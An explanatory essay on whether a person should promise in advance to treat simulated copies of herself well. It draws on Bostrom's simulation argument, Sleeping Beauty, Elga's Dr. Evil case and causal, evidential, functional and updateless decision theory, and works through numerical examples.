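# Promising in advance to treat one's own simulated copies well

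## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a person might be a person too, with experiences and a welfare of its own. Most of the philosophy on this subject is about whether we are such simulations. A smaller literature is about what someone should do if she expects simulated copies of her to exist one day. One proposal is that she should promise now to treat them well. People first made explicit promises of this kind in 2010, partly out of kindness and partly out of self-interest, because someone who can't tell whether she is the original or a copy is perhaps covered by the promise too.

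Suppose Ruth resolves today to make any simulation she later runs of herself pleasant. Ruth is the *original*, and she lives in *base reality*, the level of reality that is not a simulation. A *copy* is a simulated woman with Ruth's memories and way of deciding, up to the moment of copying. The *simulator* is whoever runs the simulation and decides how the copies fare (here an older Ruth, though it could be a stranger). The *copied period* is the stretch of Ruth's life that the simulation reproduces, and in the interesting cases it includes today. So the copy also sits at Ruth's kitchen table, remembers Ruth's childhood, and makes Ruth's resolution. A faithful simulation has to reproduce Ruth's bad days, so most of the promised pleasantness must come after the copied period ends, when the simulator no longer has a record to match.

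The resolution helps the copies if the older Ruth keeps it and would otherwise have treated them worse. That depends on her character, her resources, and whether anything holds her to her word. Whether the resolution gives Ruth, today, a reason to expect better treatment herself is a separate question. It depends on whether she can tell that she is the original, and on how her choice is related to the choices of anyone who might be simulating her. A Ruth who is certain that she lives in base reality can still help her copies while expecting nothing for herself. And a copy may take comfort from a resolution that the original later drops.

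### The simulation argument

The best-known reason for Ruth to wonder whether she is a copy comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom borrows an assumption from the philosophy of mind called substrate-independence, which holds that the right computation makes a mind, whether neurons or silicon carry it out. He then estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built with technology that engineers can already sketch, might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate that history in one second with about a millionth of its power. Bostrom calls such a run an ancestor-simulation, and he calls a civilization with the technology for it posthuman.

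Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that the interested ones run. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_P), that one in a hundred of those wants to simulate its past (f_I), and that each of these does so a million times (N_I). The product is 100, so the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated (f_sim) is 100/101, or about 99 percent. Since N_I could be far larger than a million, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is very close to zero. Bostrom therefore concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations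 at our level reach the posthuman stage, almost none that reach it run ancestor-simulations in any number, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

In 2003, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

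To get from a fraction of people to a personal degree of belief, Bostrom uses a further principle he calls bland indifference. If a fraction x of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your credence (degree of belief) that you are simulated should be x. Similarly, if x percent of people carry a stretch of junk DNA that has no outward sign, someone who hasn't been tested should be x percent confident of carrying it. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the objection that we might be early and the simulated people don't exist yet. None of these people can tell which generation they are in, so if they all guess "early", nearly all of them will be wrong.

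*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) identified and repaired a mistake in the 2003 formula. The formula goes wrong when the civilizations that run simulations had much smaller populations beforehand than the civilizations that don't. Suppose a civilization of a thousand billion people dies out, while another of one billion goes on to simulate its own history a hundred times. The formula says that 98 percent of all these people are simulated, but counting them gives about 9 percent. One of the paper's two repairs is to assume that such populations don't differ by an astronomical factor (a million, in its worked example). Ruth's case doesn't have this problem, because she only has to count copies of one woman against one original.

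Bostrom's paper also has an aside on conduct that comes close to Ruth's resolution. If nobody can be sure of living at the bottom level, everybody has to consider that simulators might reward or punish them for how they behave, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the civilization that really is at the bottom may therefore have a reason to behave ethically, which gives everyone above it more reason still. An early draft of Bostrom's paper prompted Hanson's short 2001 paper, *How To Live In A Simulation*, which drew less high-minded lessons. Hanson suggests being entertaining, keeping the famous people around you happy, caring less about the distant future, and living a praiseworthy life in case your descendants like to play God and judge people morally. He partly admits that some of these suggestions conflict. Bostrom regards Hanson's considerations as weak and partly outweighed by others.

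In both of these pictures, a watcher judges the simulated person and responds. Ruth's case needs no watcher. If Ruth is a copy of the woman running the simulation, then that woman makes decisions the way Ruth does.

### Sleeping Beauty, and how sure Ruth should be

Suppose Ruth accepts that copies of her may exist, but is unsure whether she is one of them. Her uncertainty is about *self-locating belief*, which is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like. The standard puzzle about such belief is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

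Two rules give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty keeps each possible world at its prior probability and divides that probability equally among the awakenings in it. Heads keeps its 1/2, and the two tails awakenings get 1/4 each. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she first weights each world by how many awakenings like hers it contains. Heads gets 1/2 × 1 and tails gets 1/2 × 2, so after rescaling, heads has probability 1/3 and each of the two tails awakenings also has 1/3.

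Both rules have counterintuitive consequences. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads under SSA becomes (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3. Since the experimenters wake her on Monday either way, they could wait to toss the coin until Monday night, and she would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin *not yet tossed* will land heads. Under SIA her credence is 1/2, but anyone who follows SIA must favour worlds merely because they contain more observers like themselves, and could become nearly certain, without empirical evidence, that the universe contains a great many observers.

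The Sleeping Beauty puzzle becomes Ruth's if a second person replaces the second awakening. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) contains such a variant. On tails, someone makes a copy of Beauty and puts it in a second laboratory. A visitor, Prince Probability, knows the protocol but not the outcome, and when he meets a Beauty, he assigns 1/3 to heads. If he picks one of the two laboratories at random, he has an even chance of finding someone on heads and is certain to on tails, so the probability of heads is (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. A defender of SSA can accept the Prince's answer and still deny that Beauty should share it, because he could have found an empty room and she could not.

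How Beauty should bet depends on how the bets are counted, so asking about betting doesn't settle the matter. If she wants the best expected payoff over all her awakenings, she should bet as though heads had probability 1/3. If only one bet per experiment counts, she should use 1/2. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) rejects both ways of counting and has Beauty maximize the growth rate of her wealth instead. Her betting strategy is then the same whether she plans it on Sunday or works it out on waking.

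For Ruth, SSA and SIA give very different results. Suppose she gives probability p to a world in which someone runs N copies of her present moment, and that otherwise there is only her. (Neither Bostrom nor Elga, whose work comes next, does this calculation, which just applies the two rules.) Her credence that she is a copy is p × N/(N + 1) under SSA and pN/(1 + pN) under SIA. If p is one in ten and N is 99, SSA gives just under 10 percent and SIA about 91 percent. Under SSA her credence can never exceed p, so if she doubts that anyone will simulate her, she has little personal stake in how copies fare. Under SIA, a large enough N makes her credence high even if p is small.

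The SIA expression has the same form as Bostrom's formula, with p standing for f_P × f_I. Bostrom is counting people across many civilizations that all exist, some of which simulate and some of which don't, and in a crowd like that a follower of SSA gets the same fraction. The two rules part ways when the uncertainty is about which single world is real, and that is the position Ruth is in if all she has to go on is her own future. (Whether *deciding* to run simulations is any evidence that one is in a simulation is a further dispute.)

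### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Under both SSA and SIA, people within a single world who can't tell themselves apart should divide their credence evenly among the people they might be. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, by the philosopher Adam Elga (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2004), gives the best-known defence of that step. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him, "Dup", in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so he is reading the same letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. If not, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

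Elga argues that Dr. Evil has no right to be sure he isn't Dup, so he can't dismiss the threat just because he doesn't care about duplicates. Both of them remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, and he can't use a memory they share to work out which of them he is.

Elga's general principle, Indifference, is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. A centered world is a possible world with a person and a time marked in it as "you, now". Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Without the restriction to one possible world, you would have to give equal credence to every indistinguishable predicament in every possible world, and so be as confident of being a brain in a vat as of being yourself. Elga calls this absurd. Under Indifference, Ruth should therefore give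 each candidate a credence of 1/(N + 1) given that N copies exist, but the principle doesn't settle how likely that world is. It also covers differences of time, so the division stays the same even if the copies run fifty years later than the original.

Elga's argument for even odds uses a coin toss. Researchers toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and, whatever the result, duplicate a sleeping man called Al. When Al wakes, he faces four possibilities: heads and he is Al, heads and he is the duplicate, tails and he is Al, or tails and he is the duplicate. Elga claims that Al's credence in heads should be 10 percent. It should still be 10 percent on the supposition that he is Al, because the toss had nothing to do with the duplication. It should also be 10 percent on the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate. The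 last two claims imply that "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are equally probable. Since tails has a probability of 90 percent, each gets 45 percent. "Heads and Al" must then be 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for "heads and duplicate", so Al should be as confident that he is Al as that he is the duplicate.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about the mixed supposition. Elga supports this claim with another case, in which the researchers wake Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and keep the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knew beforehand that somebody would wake feeling just like this, so he has learned nothing about the coin.

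Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular, because the verdict about the coma case holds only for someone who has already assumed indifference. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more broadly that principles of this kind treat plain ignorance as though it were a known risk, such as a fifty-fifty chance, and that they lead to incoherence in some paradoxical cases. Elga mentions a milder view, which he credits to Jim Pryor, on which Al's memories of being Al still count for a little, so he should lean slightly towards believing he is Al. Ruth can accept this view. It lowers her credence that she is a copy, but not to zero, and even a small credence gives her a stake if enough is at risk.

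Given Indifference, Dr. Evil should think it as likely as not that he is Dup. Elga concludes that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture, but is "not entirely comfortable" with this. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and each to be tortured if it surrendered. With a hundred of them, his credence that he is Dup would fall to 1 in 102, so he should not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race".

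Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't rule out being one of the brains just because he remembers building them. The memory is good evidence that *Dr. Evil* built them, but no evidence that the one remembering is Dr. Evil. The same goes for Ruth's memory of having made a resolution, which every later copy shares. Dr. Evil's defence is nasty, but it resembles Ruth's plan because he arranges how his duplicates will fare in order to change what he himself should expect.

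### Newcomb's problem and four ways of choosing

Dr. Evil has an ordinary causal reason to surrender. If he is Dup, surrendering causes him to be treated well, because the Force is watching Dup. If Ruth is a copy, however, her original decides how she is treated, and nothing she resolves at her simulated table can affect the original's world unless the simulator is watching and cares. Her resolution is still evidence of what her original resolved, because the original sat at the same table with the same memories and so very probably resolved the same thing. Decision theories differ on whether that evidence is a reason to make the resolution, and they differ most clearly in a puzzle about two boxes.

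Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version given by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box. The transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and the opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the thousand behind.

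*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Because the contents of the box are already fixed, the agent gives the same probability q to its being full whichever act she chooses. Taking one box is then worth q × 1,000,000 dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more, so she takes both. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about the world. Taking one box is news that the million is 99 percent likely to be there. An agent following EDT therefore expects 990,000 dollars if she takes one box and 11,000 if she takes both, so she takes one.

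Most people find both appealing. Defenders of CDT object that EDT amounts to what David Lewis called managing the news, and in some cases they are right. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes one such case. An agent will lose 150 million dollars if a certain scandal is real, which she thinks is 0.4 percent likely. An honest researcher who predicts her perfectly sends a letter asking for 100 million. He sends it only if there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal and she won't. Once she has the letter, her paying would mean that there is no scandal, so under EDT she pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. It only makes her the kind of agent who gets such letters 99.6 percent of the time.

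*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to keep the million without paying the blackmailer. The agent treats her decision as the output of a procedure, and chooses as if she were fixing that output wherever the procedure runs. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to. In the same way, the predictor's accurate model of the agent must reach the same decision as she does, so if she takes one box, the predictor will have filled it. Whether there is a scandal doesn't depend on the output of her procedure, so FDT gives her no reason to pay the blackmailer.

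The case nearest to Ruth's is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin. Each gets a million if both cooperate and a thousand if both defect. If only one defects, she gets a million and a thousand and the other gets nothing. Under CDT each defects, because her choice doesn't affect her twin's, while under EDT and FDT each cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the twin needn't be exact. In their version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With a twin who matches the agent 90 percent of the time, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

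*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the rule of following the policy that looked best before one learned one's own situation. An *ex ante policy* is a plan that covers every situation and is judged before the agent knows which one she is in. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the thousand behind *on seeing the million*. Once the agent sees the million, her choice can't give her any further good news, so under both EDT and CDT she takes both boxes, which is why she rarely sees the million. Under UDT she follows the policy that looked best before she saw the boxes, and takes only the second. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that FDT gives the same answer here,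 and they treat FDT as this updatelessness combined with a logical notion of causation. They add that nobody has a formal account of logical causation, so an FDT agent can't yet find out, even in principle, which things in the world depend on her decision procedure. This is a problem for Ruth, because an older woman at a keyboard and a younger one at a table are not like two calculators doing the same sum, and Ruth would need to know how far one woman's choice settles the other's.

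### Promising, and the hitchhiker in the city

A promise of Ruth's kind is a *pre-commitment*, a decision made now that fixes, or is meant to fix, what she will do later. The standard example of why someone would want to make one is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert with no cash. A selfish driver who reads people almost perfectly stops and offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw a thousand dollars there and give it to him. He will drive her only if he predicts that she will pay, and he has no way to make her pay once they arrive.

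Once the hitchhiker reaches the city, she is out of danger. Paying causes nothing good, so under CDT she keeps the money. She also keeps it under EDT, because she already knows she is safe and paying would not be evidence of any further benefit. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. A hitchhiker who follows FDT or UDT would pay, so the driver gives her the ride.

Followers of CDT are willing to bind themselves in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent will gladly accept a device that forces her to take one box in Newcomb's problem if she is offered it before the predictor makes a prediction, because binding herself then causes the million dollars to be there. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that in the transparent version, the expected payoff is about $11,000 without a binding commitment and $990,010 with one. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent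 doesn't need the device, since she can just act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act.

For a CDT agent, then, the timing of a commitment matters a great deal. Soares and Fallenstein observe that in the twin's dilemma, someone who can rewrite one twin after the copying but before the choice should, according to CDT, rewrite it to defect. Ruth can't avoid this problem by promising early. Her copies relive the day of the promise, so at no moment that day can she know that the copying hasn't happened yet.

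It also matters who can read the promise. A *private* pre-commitment is known only to Ruth and to the copies who inherit the memory of it, while others can read or check a *public* one. Ruth's is private so far. When the older Ruth has the machine, after the copied period has ended, she is in the position of the hitchhiker at the cash machine. Any comfort the promise gave her came years ago, and keeping her word will take computing time that she could use for something else. Unlike the hitchhiker, she had no driver reading her face when she made the promise, and only her copies and her younger self relied on it.

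## The first promises to one's own copies, 2010

Two people published versions of Ruth's idea in 2010. Paul Almond, who wrote essays on philosophy and artificial intelligence for his own website, argued that a civilization has a selfish reason to be kind to the people it simulates, but he made no promise himself. A member of the discussion forum LessWrong who writes as jimrandomh announced that he had already bound himself, as firmly as he could, to treat copies of himself decently. At first, he only hinted at an argument for doing so.

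### Almond's argument about civilizations

Part 1 of Almond's *On Causation and Correlation* argues that EDT is correct, and Part 2 works out what follows if it is. Oesterheld quotes Part 2 at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He treats Part 2 and a third essay, *Can you retroactively put yourself in a computer simulation?*, as applications of what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Hofstadter illustrated the idea with a game for twenty people who can't communicate. Each player either gives $2 to every other player or takes $5. Each gets $38 if all twenty give and $5 if all twenty take. As in the twin's dilemma, a player always gets $5 more by taking, but players who know that they think alike have a reason to give.

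Almond applies this to civilizations with similar histories. Suppose people here decide to develop the means of simulating whole societies. Under EDT, their decision is evidence that similar civilizations do the same, including any that might be simulating our world based on their own past. That counts against the first of Bostrom's three possibilities, that almost no civilizations develop the technology. If people here then run the simulations, that counts against the second, that almost nobody who could run them does. The third possibility, that almost everyone like us is simulated, becomes more likely at each step. Almond calls this relation "meta-causing", although the civilization's choice is only correlated with similar choices elsewhere and doesn't cause them.

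A civilization that would hate to be in a simulation therefore has a reason, under EDT, not to build any. In a later academic paper, *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene makes the related claim that anyone who thinks our civilization will one day run many simulations of its ancestry should think we are probably in one now. Almond also argues that this belief depends partly on whether the civilization decides to run simulations, so the civilization has some influence over which belief it will have grounds for.

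By the same reasoning, if we are kind to the people we simulate, that is evidence that whoever may be simulating us is kind too. Almond argues that people who would welcome a kind simulator, who could protect them from extinction or give them an afterlife, should make many kind simulations to raise the probability that they are living in one. A civilization that can simulate others but can't yet upload its own minds might in this way "pluck an afterlife out of nowhere for itself". Even a civilization without the computers could start by setting up a law or a company to ensure that its successors run many ancestor simulations, each with an afterlife at the end. Almond adds that a reader of the essay might found such an organization. Founding it would be a pre-commitment like Ruth's, and any simulation of the founders' time would include the founding.

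Oesterheld points out that abstaining may achieve very little. If any one civilization can run vastly more simulations than there are civilizations in base reality, most people like us are simulated whatever we do. In Bostrom's formula, if f_P × f_I × N_I is 100, as in the earlier illustration, 99 percent of people like us are simulated. If by abstaining we learn that only half as many civilizations run simulations as we had thought, the product falls to 50 and the simulated fraction falls to 50/51, or 98 percent. Kindness doesn't have this problem. If 99 percent of people like us are simulated, and our being kind raises the share of simulations that are kind from 50 to 60 percent, our chance of being in a kind one rises by almost ten percentage points. So Almond's case for abstaining gets weaker as the number of simulations grows, while his case for being kind gets stronger.

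Another doubt concerns *why* the decisions of two civilizations should go together. Perhaps people in both places follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion. Or perhaps computing happens to be cheap in both places, so that both drift into simulating their ancestors without much reasoning at all. In either case our decision is evidence about theirs, and EDT makes no distinction. FDT counts only the shared reasoning, because nothing that we decide settles what computing costs. A civilization that stayed away from the technology in order to go on believing that simulations are infeasible would be doing what David Lewis accused EDT of recommending, which was to manage the news. (A defender of EDT can answer that people who are deciding already know how cheap computing looks, so their decision adds little news about it.)

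Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", but they deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, since FDT and other rivals of EDT also recommend taking one box. Similarly, someone can accept Almond's argument for kindness without accepting EDT, to the extent that simulators reason as we do.

Almond knew that "controlling" a settled fact sounds odd. In comments on LessWrong, under the name PaulAlmond, he suggested that someone who picks up a glass might say she has *found out* that she was predisposed to pick it up. He also sketched a version of Newcomb's problem that he thought might be feasible. A subject wearing brain-monitoring equipment sits in front of two buttons, one for taking one box and one for taking both. A message warns her that she is about to decide. Over the next second or two,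 a computer reads the decision forming in her brain and fills the simulated boxes accordingly. A second message then tells her to press a button immediately. By the time she knows what she has chosen, the process that produced her choice has already determined what is in the boxes. If this is the right way to look at choosing, a civilization that chooses to be kind finds out what civilizations like it are disposed to do. A causal decision theorist can accept this description and still deny that what a choice would reveal is a reason to make it.

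Almond didn't think that evidence of this kind matters much in ordinary life, and Oesterheld agrees. Few people on Earth think so much alike that one person's choice is good evidence of another's, and most can influence each other directly anyway. Oesterheld's case depends on a universe with so many similar agents that even faint correlations add up. Copies of a single person are another exception. There may be only a handful of them, but their choices are almost perfectly correlated.

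### The promise on LessWrong

The LessWrong promise came out of a discussion of religion. The opening post suggested that some form of faith might help people live by their values, and that running ancestor simulations would be the ultimate way to find out which form. A reader replied with the outline of a horror story. In the story, he downloads some software in 2020 and runs many simulations of his past self, each infected with a different irrational habit of mind, to see which does best. The narrator is one of these simulations and doesn't know which habit he has.

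In response, jimrandomh wrote that he had pre-committed never to run a simulation of himself that fares worse than the person it copies. He thought this might follow from UDT, but he wasn't sure, because his values change over time.

His promise requires that any copy he runs be no worse off than its original. It doesn't oblige him to run any simulations, whereas Almond's reasoning favours running a great many kind ones. He may reproduce a miserable day exactly, but he may not add a poison that the original never took. The promise also restricts when he may stop a simulation, because a copy switched off after a simulated week is worse off for losing the decades that its original went on to enjoy.

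One member objected that people can't easily pre-commit to anything, and would be foolish to try without thinking about it for a very long time. The man who wrote the horror story didn't believe that the promise follows from UDT, because someone with a short past and a long future might learn enough from the simulations to outweigh the copies' suffering. In his story, one cruel experiment on a few weeks of his youth might improve the next fifty years.

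In reply, jimrandomh granted that UDT alone doesn't lead to the promise, and called the whole subject wild speculation. He thought UDT does lead to it when combined with many common ways of valuing outcomes, such as discounting the future exponentially. At 5 percent a year, a benefit of 100 in thirty years is worth 100 × 0.95³⁰ today, or about 21, while suffering that begins this week counts almost in full. So if he may be a copy whose suffering is about to start, a distant gain for the original does little to make up for it.

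The argument depends on when the delay is counted from, which jimrandomh didn't specify. In base-reality time, the copies suffer in the year the older man runs them, and he starts to benefit soon afterwards, so discounting hardly favours either side. It favours the copies only if he counts from the present as he experiences it, when for all he knows he is one of them. UDT uses roughly that starting point, since it evaluates plans from before the agent learns which person he is.

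He also argued that being halted may be bad enough in itself to outweigh whatever the simulator learns. But a simulator with the resources to keep a simulation going can make up for most of the bad things in it by improving the simulated world after extracting the data. From this, jimrandomh concluded that if you live in a simulation made by your own future self, and that self follows UDT and has enough computing power, you will end up in a heaven of some sort.

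Whether later happiness can compensate for earlier suffering is a moral question, and not everyone would say yes. If it can, the experimenter can collect his data and still keep his promise, as long as he has the resources to give the copies that happiness afterward.

Finally, he argued that anyone who becomes able to run long simulations of her past selves should run *rescue simulations* of them. A rescue simulation reproduces a bad stretch of someone's life, then continues into a better one than the original had. Although this doesn't alter the past, it changes what a person in the middle of a bad stretch can expect, because she may be one of the copies that will be rescued.

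A rescue also creates more bad days. Suppose that a certain day was worth −15 to the woman who lived it. She later runs nine copies of the day, at a cost to herself of 5, and gives each copy a sequel worth +10. For someone living that day, the day itself is worth −15 whatever happens next, and the rescue policy adds an average of (9 × 10 − 5)/10, or 8.5. She would be glad of the policy. Someone adding up the whole result from outside has to include nine new days at −15 each. The rescue then comes to 9 × (10 − 15) − 5, which is −50, and it would have been better to leave the past alone. With a sequel worth +100, the sum becomes 9 × (100 − 15) − 5, or +760. So the sequel has to be long or very good, or the rescuer will have made nine people miserable in order to save them. (These figures are an illustration and don't come from the forum exchange.)

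### Ada's week

Neither Almond nor jimrandomh calculated what a promise to one's copies would be worth. The following example does so for a woman named Ada. With probability 1/2, Ada will one day be able to run nine copies of the week she is living through now. Each copied week matches hers exactly, so nobody can tell during the week who is the original. After the week, harsh runs end in unpleasant experiments that teach the older Ada something useful, while kind runs continue into a pleasant life that she pays for. In the table, 0 is the value of Ada's life if nobody runs any simulations.

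| What the older Ada does | Original | Each of nine copies | Total for all ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh runs | +5 | −10 | 5 − 90 = −85 | −8.5 |
| Kind runs | −5 | +10 | −5 + 90 = +85 | +8.5 |
| No runs | 0 | (none exist) | 0 | 0 |

If Ada knew that there were ten of her but had no idea which one she was, she should expect the average of what the ten get. She doesn't know that there are ten, so she has to multiply that average by P, her credence that she is in the world with copies. In the other world she gets 0 in any case.

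Under SSA, P is the prior probability, 1/2. The kind policy is then worth 1/2 × 8.5, or +4.25, and the harsh policy −4.25. Under SIA, the world with copies gets a weight of 1/2 × 10 = 5 and the world without gets 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, so P is 5/5.5, or 10/11. The kind policy is then worth 10/11 × 8.5, or about +7.7, and the harsh policy about −7.7.

The general case has N copies, a benefit b to each copy and a cost c to the original. Someone in the world with copies has a chance of 1/(N + 1) of being the original, who loses c, and a chance of N/(N + 1) of being a copy, who gains b. Adding these gives (Nb − c)/(N + 1). Multiplying by the credence that the copies exist gives

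value of a kind policy = P(Nb − c)/(N + 1)

With Ada's figures, Nb − c is 9 × 10 − 5, or 85, and dividing by 10 gives the 8.5 from the table.

The value is positive whenever Nb is greater than c, whatever P is. Ada can therefore tell whether a kind policy beats running nothing without choosing between SSA and SIA, or even knowing how likely the copies are. In her case a single copy would be enough, since Nb would be 10 and c is 5.

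P matters when the promise has an immediate cost. Suppose making it properly requires a lawyer, whose fee comes to 6 on the same scale. Everyone who makes the promise pays the fee this week, whether she is the original, a copy or an Ada whom nobody ever simulates. A follower of SIA will pay it because she values the promise at 7.7, but a follower of SSA won't, because she values it at only 4.25.

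The two rules differ most when N is very large and the copies are unlikely to exist. If p is the prior probability that they will exist, the value approaches p × b under SSA and b under SIA as N grows.

All of this assumes that the older Ada will do what the younger one resolved, even though by then she will have good reason not to. It also assumes that Ada's resolution this week holds only if her original's does, and vice versa. That is easy to accept if the copied week is exact, but less so if it is a rough reconstruction from diaries and photographs, because the copy might then have a different temperament.

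### When harsh runs would pay

The objection on LessWrong was that knowledge might be worth the suffering. Let g be what the original gains from harsh runs and h what each copy loses. By the same steps as before, a harsh policy is worth P(g − Nh)/(N + 1), so it is better than running nothing if g is greater than Nh. For Ada, g would have to be more than 90, but the experiments bring her only 5. For harsh runs to be better than the kind runs she could have made instead, g − Nh would have to be more than 85, so g would have to be more than 175.

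Such gains are possible. If the experiments led to a cure for a disease that would otherwise kill her, the gain might be more than 175. Harsh runs also become easier to justify as the number of copies falls. With one copy, and Ada's other figures unchanged, a harsh run beats running nothing once g is more than 10 and beats a kind run once g is more than 15. So the objection is sound unless something like jimrandomh's discounting, or his view of what it is to be halted, answers it. Without such an answer, UDT and self-interest together don't support an unconditional promise never to mistreat a copy, only a promise with an exception for large gains from few copies.

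The copies' losses might also count for less. In the same LessWrong comments, Almond denied that all copies count equally. In his view, a mind has a *measure*, or weight, which is lower the longer the program needed to pick that mind out from the physical system that runs it. Compressing a trillion nearly identical minds into one file doesn't yield a trillion full-weight people, because finding each one takes extra information, which makes the program longer.

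Suppose each of Ada's copies has a weight w, where the original's weight is 1. Harsh runs then total 5 − 90w and kind runs −5 + 90w, so the harsh total is higher only if w is below 1/18. A simulator with limited resources would be the most likely to compress her copies, so on Almond's view the copies that take the fewest resources to run would also have the weakest claim on her. Elga's Indifference principle rules this out, since it doesn't depend on what is running a mind. Almond expected people to dispute his view, and what gives a mind its weight is still an open question.

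Harsh runs also benefit a selfish Ada who is certain that she is the original, without any special assumptions. She compares +5 with −5 and with 0, and ignores the nine copies. Her choice therefore depends entirely on what she knows when she makes it.

### Before, during and after the copied period

Suppose Ada considers the promise on Sunday, and the copies are made from a scan of her brain on Monday morning. All nine copies will remember that Sunday, but none will have lived through it, so Ada knows she isn't one of them. If she follows CDT, she can see that a binding promise will make nine women better off. If she is selfish, whether that benefits her depends on whom she counts as her future self. If she counts only the woman who gets up from the scanner, the promise brings her an expected loss of 1/2 × 5, or 2.5, and no benefit. If she counts all ten women equally, it brings her an expected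 gain of 1/2 × 8.5, or 4.25, and she makes it.

The figure is the same as the one for SSA, but it involves no uncertainty about who she is. SIA doesn't raise it, because only one woman in either world is living through Sunday.

According to Oesterheld, a CDT agent would rewrite herself to cooperate with copies that come into being later, but not with similar agents far away, because she can causally affect only the later copies. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) claims more broadly that agents who follow CDT or EDT would, if they could, choose to imitate an agent who follows timeless decision theory, from which FDT later grew. Oesterheld also notes that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, near-copies of each of us branch off all the time. On that interpretation, everybody has to do something like counting ten women as their future selves, strange as that may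 seem. If Ada already plans for all her branches, she has little reason to leave out her simulations.

EDT and FDT give the same answer as CDT about Sunday because nobody else is making Ada's Sunday decision. Her choice is therefore not evidence about anyone who might be simulating her, and her procedure has no other instance whose output she could determine.

Ada can use this only if she knows when the copied period starts, and a private resolution made at home, without a scanner, doesn't guarantee a starting date. An older Ada with better records might decide to start the copied period on Saturday, and then the woman deliberating on Sunday could be a copy.

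On Wednesday, in the middle of the copied week, Ada's credences depend on whether she uses SSA or SIA. Under SSA, she gives a credence of 1/2 to there being no copies, 1/20 to being the original in the world with copies, and 9/20 to being a copy. If she makes a binding promise, she will lose 5 if she is the original and the machine arrives, but the promise causes nothing if she is a copy. As a selfish follower of CDT, she therefore values it at 1/20 × (−5), or −0.25. Under SIA, her credence that she is the original with copies is 1/11 and the promise is worth about −0.45, so she declines under either theory.

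The result is uncomfortable for her. She thinks it quite likely that she is a copy whose comfort depends on an Ada who reasons exactly like this. She hopes that her original made the promise, and she expects that her original didn't. (Several philosophers have since tried to bring CDT to a happier answer.)

EDT's calculation for Ada differs from CDT's only by one added term. If she promises, that is overwhelming evidence that her original promised on the same Wednesday, so if she is a copy, she can expect +10. Under SSA, this adds 9/20 × 10, or 4.5, to the −0.25, which gives the 4.25 found earlier. Under SIA, it adds 9/11 × 10, or about 8.2, for a total of about 7.7.

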